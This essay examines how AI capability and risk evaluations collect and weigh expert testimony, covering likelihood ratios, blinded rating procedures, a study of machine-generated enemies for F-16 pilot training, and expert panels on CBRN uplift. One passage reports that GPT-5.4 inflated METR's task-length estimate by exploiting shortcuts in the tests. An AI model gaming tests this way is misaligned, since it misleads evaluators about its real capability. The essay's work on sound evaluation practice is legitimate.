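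The new estimate also doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in April. The company had interviewed the people behind its recent advances and concluded that AI had not helped them much, and METR agrees that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. But outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

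## How should an evaluation collect and weigh expert testimony?

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about one model and 18 about the next, and many of the game contests had only one human player. With so few witnesses, an evaluator has to decide how much each remark should count. The likelihood ratio, which can help to judge whether a move shows an aim, works for remarks as well:

odds after the remark = odds before × (chance of the remark if the claim is true / chance of the remark if it is false)

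As an illustration, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a program is at least 200 Elo points stronger than the expert who is about to play it. After the games, the expert calls it "the best I have faced". If experts say this 80% of the time when a program is that strong and 40% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. This doubles the odds from 30:70 to 60:70, which raises the evaluator's estimate to about 46%.

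| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One expert says "the best I have faced" | 2 | 46% |
| One expert has the chance to say it and doesn't | 1/3 | 12.5% |
| Three independent experts say it | 8 | 77% |
| Three experts who watched the same games say it | 2.5 | 52% |
| The program wins 5–0 | 8 | 78% |

The fourth row is based on the assumption that once one expert has praised the program, each of the others will praise it 95% of the time if the program is much stronger and 85% of the time if it isn't. The experts all saw the same lucky or unlucky games, so the second and third opinions add little.

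A program 200 points stronger wins each game 76% of the time, so it wins five in a row about 25% of the time. An evenly matched program does so about 3% of the time, which gives the ratio of 8. But that ratio compares only these two possibilities. A program 100 points stronger would win all five games about 11% of the time, so the ratio between a 200-point lead and a 100-point lead is only 2.4.

Multiplying the ratio of 8 for the score by the 2 for the remark would also be a mistake, because someone who has just lost 5–0 will probably praise the program whether it was much stronger or merely lucky. If he would praise it 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, the 8 should be multiplied by only 1.06.

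### A procedure for collecting testimony

An evaluator can make testimony more informative by planning how to collect it. Each of these steps removes a particular error:

1. Fix the version and record its settings, so that nobody applies a verdict on one system to another. OpenAI's Dota 2 program lost to professionals at the game's biggest event of 2018 and beat the world champions the following April, as Canaan and colleagues recount.
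2. Record the expert's forecast before play. Otherwise he may later believe that he expected what happened, and nobody can tell how much the contest changed his mind.
3. Ask for numbers, such as how many of the next 20 games the expert would expect to win. Two people can mean very different things by "very strong", and further games can't easily prove either of them wrong.
4. Hide which opponents are human, because people see more or less of a mind in an opponent depending on what they think it is.
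5. Include opponents whose strength the evaluator already knows. This shows whether the expert also praises weak ones.
6. Take statements before the expert knows the result, to avoid a bias towards the winner. A player can't help knowing that he has lost, but an evaluator can question him at set points during play and show other experts recordings that stop before the end.
7. Ask what the expert saw, and only then how he explains it. "It bet ten times the pot" is something a log can confirm, whereas "it could see my cards" needs a different check. Keeping the two apart stops an accurate observation from making a poor explanation look better.
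8. Publish every answer, so that readers don't see only the ones that suit the publisher.

For general AI models, the settings include the scaffolding and the budget of tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. An expert who tried the model for an afternoon on a small budget might honestly describe a much weaker system than a determined user would have.

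Testing experts against opponents of known strength also gives the percentages needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. Suppose 20 experts play a program rated 200 points above them and another 20 play one at their own level. If 16 in the first group and eight in the second call their opponent "the best I have faced", the ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 3.6. Even 40 experts would give only a rough figure, and without such a trial an evaluator would have to guess the ratio.

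Publishing only selected answers can mislead readers more than it seems. Suppose a company asks three independent experts about its program and publishes one remark calling it "the best I have faced." The chance that at least one expert would say this is 99% if the program is much stronger and 78% if it isn't. A reader who knows this and initially thought there was a 30% chance that the program was much stronger should raise that estimate only to about 35%. If the reader could see that the other two experts declined to say it, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

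Readers often can't tell what is missing from published testimony. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check facts. It also says that payment never depends on the result, which removes one reason for assessors to flatter.

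### Five instructors rate simulated enemies

In *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) used several of these steps to study whether machine learning could produce simulated enemies as suitable for training Dutch F-16 pilots as the ones professionals wrote by hand. An enemy can win simulated fights in ways that teach a pilot nothing, so counting wins wouldn't answer that question.

Professionals had written behaviour for four formations of four enemy aircraft. Toubman generated an alternative version of each with dynamic scripting, a method that builds behaviour from a list of rules and gives more weight to the rules that lead to wins. Sixteen serving pilots and one former pilot, flying in teams of four, faced the formations in random order without knowing which ones used the professionals' behaviour and which used the generated behaviour.

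Five other pilots, all weapons instructors, rated the enemies without having fought them. They watched recordings from two of the teams and filled in a form with nine statements. For eight of these, the instructors rated how often something happened, from "never" to "always", such as the enemy forcing the pilots to change their tactical plan. The ninth was about whether the enemy had tested the pilots' skills.

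Toubman and four former instructors had first tried to tie the points on each scale to incidents that anyone could observe, but they couldn't find incidents that summed up a whole fight, so the form relied on the raters' sense of what mattered. Some raters were uneasy about using "gut feeling", although they accepted that nobody would need their judgment if the behaviour could be fully measured.

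An ordinary statistical test starts by assuming that two groups are the same and looks for a difference. A small, noisy study may find none even when there is one. This is a weakness of the test in which Milani and colleagues asked whether judges could tell a person from an AI better than chance. Toubman instead started by assuming that the average ratings differed by at least a margin δ, and looked for evidence that

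−δ < average for generated enemies − average for handwritten enemies < δ

Six of the nine statements passed. The generated enemies scored higher on two others, which made them seem more challenging. For example, they averaged 3.9 out of 5 for coming close enough to affect the pilots' tactics, while the handwritten ones averaged 3.2. The result for the last statement was inconclusive.

The margins were wide, from 0.6 to 1 point on a five-point scale where one point separates "sometimes" from "often". The test also treated about 50 ratings per statement as independent, although they came from five people watching 16 recordings. Agreement between the raters was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

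A form like this can also ask for judgments that experts can't make, as happened with Toubman's raters. The question about whether the enemy aircraft flew realistically got the fewest answers, and some raters said they had no way to judge it. In a trial run, two instructors said they couldn't rate the enemy's intelligence without knowing how experienced the human pilots were, so Toubman gave the raters that information. An evaluator should give experts the facts they need to make a judgment while hiding others that might bias them.

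Toubman concluded that the generated enemies were valid for training "to a moderate extent". He sounded more confident in Militaire Spectator's *Virtual self-learning enemies keep pilots on top of their game*, where he said the instructors had confirmed that the generated enemies were "at least as good" as the handwritten ones. Publishing the nine results lets readers judge which description fits better.

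### Experts who probe general AI models

AI companies use similar forms when they ask specialists how dangerous a model might be. OpenAI calls this expert probing and separates it from red teaming, in which people attack a model's safeguards. The specialists try their own scenarios and then complete a survey. For GPT-5, biology experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They could base the first score on their own experience, but for the second they had to imagine what a beginner would find difficult.

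In April 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate how much Claude Mythos Preview could help someone cause a biological or chemical catastrophe. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. Anthropic said it would treat a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that the model had reached the lower of its two danger levels. For the higher level, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

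A written scale and a stated rule are much better than a general impression, but they don't enable every expert to use the whole scale. Several experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might be partly because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. If so, the people least able to judge the answers would praise them most. A specialist in the relevant field could check this by marking the same conversations.

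In September 2026 Anthropic plotted every expert's rating of a later model, Mythos 5.1. Two chemistry experts rated its help 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third rated it 0. Their average would be 2, the same as the biologists' median, but none of the three chemists held that view. The useful next step would be to find out whether the third chemist had asked harder questions, used the model badly or noticed mistakes that the others missed.

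Both panels also used earlier snapshots of the models. Anthropic considered these representative of the released versions, partly because the Mythos Preview snapshot had done similarly well on automated tests. That is reasonable evidence, but weaker than testing the released version.

An evaluator can learn little from ratings of a model's help unless they know what people could have done without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a study of a pre-release model at Amazon. In the study, 527 people with limited training wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some with the model and some with only an internet search. The experts who scored the plans didn't know which writers had used the model.

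At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan independently. If their scores differed by three points or more on an 11-point scale, another expert scored the plan. Gupta and colleagues also decided beforehand that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written with the model from the start and for plans revised with it.

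The experts judged at least some of the model-assisted work to be of expert quality for all four types of weapon, including 69% of the plans in the chemical group. But the model made a material difference only for radiological weapons. A panel that saw only the model-assisted work might have concluded that the model was dangerous in all four fields.

The experts were still predicting whether plans would work, since nobody could safely carry them out. Hiding who had used the model made the comparison fairer, but it couldn't show that the predictions were right.

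### The case for measured results alone

Some evaluators want to rely much less on experts' opinions. Their strongest evidence is how often experts disagree. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), chemists rated steps for making complicated molecules, some proposed by a program and some from published work. Their agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.4 conventionally counts as poor. On each of the four rating scales, at least one chemist's ratings favoured the opposite side from the combined result.

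A small panel can easily miss a modest effect. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) describes two experts who rated the work of AI systems with and without added instructions. The instructions seemed to improve quality by 0.39 points, but the experts' ratings of the same work differed by 0.67 points on average. The sample was too small to establish whether the improvement was real, though averaging over many more pieces of work might have done so.

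Expert panels are also slow, and companies often choose the panelists. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably hadn't reached the higher danger level for chemical and biological weapons. But it criticizes the decision for relying too much on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. It recommends larger panels, new automated tests and assessment by outsiders.

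Gupta and colleagues accept that red teaming can reveal a dangerous ability, but argue that by itself it can't show whether a model systematically helps people more than existing tools do. Bakker (2026) also wants evaluators to measure how much more harm people could do with a model than with conventional tools. That proposal would reduce the role of static benchmarks as well as expert impressions, because an exam score doesn't show what a person can accomplish with the model.

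### The case for leaning on experts

Automated tests don't stay useful for long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card, complains that some of the company's most important evaluations have become "largely vibe checks" because the models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. Once every new model passes, another pass gives almost no evidence of how much better that model is than the last one.

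A test can also measure the wrong thing, and it can take human judgment to find that out. Anthropic plans to drop an automated biology test because its grader may reject valid answers and accept ones that wouldn't work. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. OpenAI reports that removing these cut the estimate to about six hours.

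The choice of test conditions also affects measured results. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision estimate that people taking one of Anthropic's automated tests had two to ten times the model's resources. If the reviewers are right, the comparison could understate the model's capability.

Some qualities, such as believability, have no agreed score. Toubman's first generated enemies sometimes alternated between attacking one aircraft and defending against another. He thought this might work quite well in automated fights, but it was so unlike a human that he changed the method before pilots flew against them. Even Volz and Naujoks, who want much better measurement in games, accept that believability is hard to measure automatically. They also say that a benchmark should never be the only criterion for success, because researchers would design programs to suit it.

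Disagreement between experts is less of a problem when an evaluation uses many experts. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts cast more than 6,000 votes on pairs of research ideas written by AI. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 57% of the time on overall quality. Yet the final ranking of the AI systems hardly changed when the researchers left out half the experts at random.

If each vote has a 60% chance of being right and the votes are independent, the majority of 101 votes will be right about 98% of the time. But a larger panel can't correct a shared bias. If most experts prefer confident writing, adding votes makes the majority more likely to favor it.

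Experts and automated scores can also check each other. Two engineers rated 30 results from *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build simulations of engineering systems, without seeing the automated scores or discussing their ratings. The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the engineers' average, slightly above the 0.87 between the two engineers. This is good evidence that the scoring program can rank similar work, but the program could still fail on a new kind of solution or if later systems learn to exploit it.

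A measured result should normally count for more than an expert's impression when the test is sound and measures the ability in question, because it usually includes more attempts and depends less on what anyone expected. For example, a grandmaster's opinion should hardly change an estimate based on a thousand rated games. Expert testimony deserves the most weight when no such result exists, when a system fails in a way the test's designers didn't foresee, or when there is reason to think the test is faulty. Even then, a specific account of what went wrong should count for more than a general verdict.

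### Turning a remark into a test

Much of this disagreement matters less if evaluators use testimony to decide what to measure next. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) say that OpenAI's work with outside red teamers can uncover new risks and lead to new measurements and automated tests. Anthropic likewise used its form for Mythos Preview to ask about eight abilities that experts had identified as limiting earlier models.

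The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes a related method called bottleneck assessment. Domain experts say which abilities would remove the main obstacles to causing severe harm, and evaluators then test whether a model has them. The experts could be wrong about which obstacles matter, but they don't have to judge whether the model can overcome them.

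Suppose an expert says that an AI system loses track of its plan whenever a task changes halfway through. An evaluator could test this by giving the system 100 tasks that change and 100 that don't, keeping the two groups as similar as possible in other ways. If the system completed 60 of the first group and 80 of the second, luck alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 500. If the two scores were close, the expert had probably made too much of a few failures. Either way, the result wouldn't depend on the expert's reputation.

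The test should also use tasks the expert hasn't seen, since the failures that prompted the remark may have been unusually bad luck. Another team could then repeat the test with a different method. In a separate report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of check to see whether a developer's safety conclusions still hold.

David Wu's early observation that Go networks had trouble with ring-shaped groups would have been very weak evidence about KataGo's overall strength, since the program was beating almost everyone. But testing it with a few hundred games that started from positions with rings might have exposed the weakness before an attacker did.
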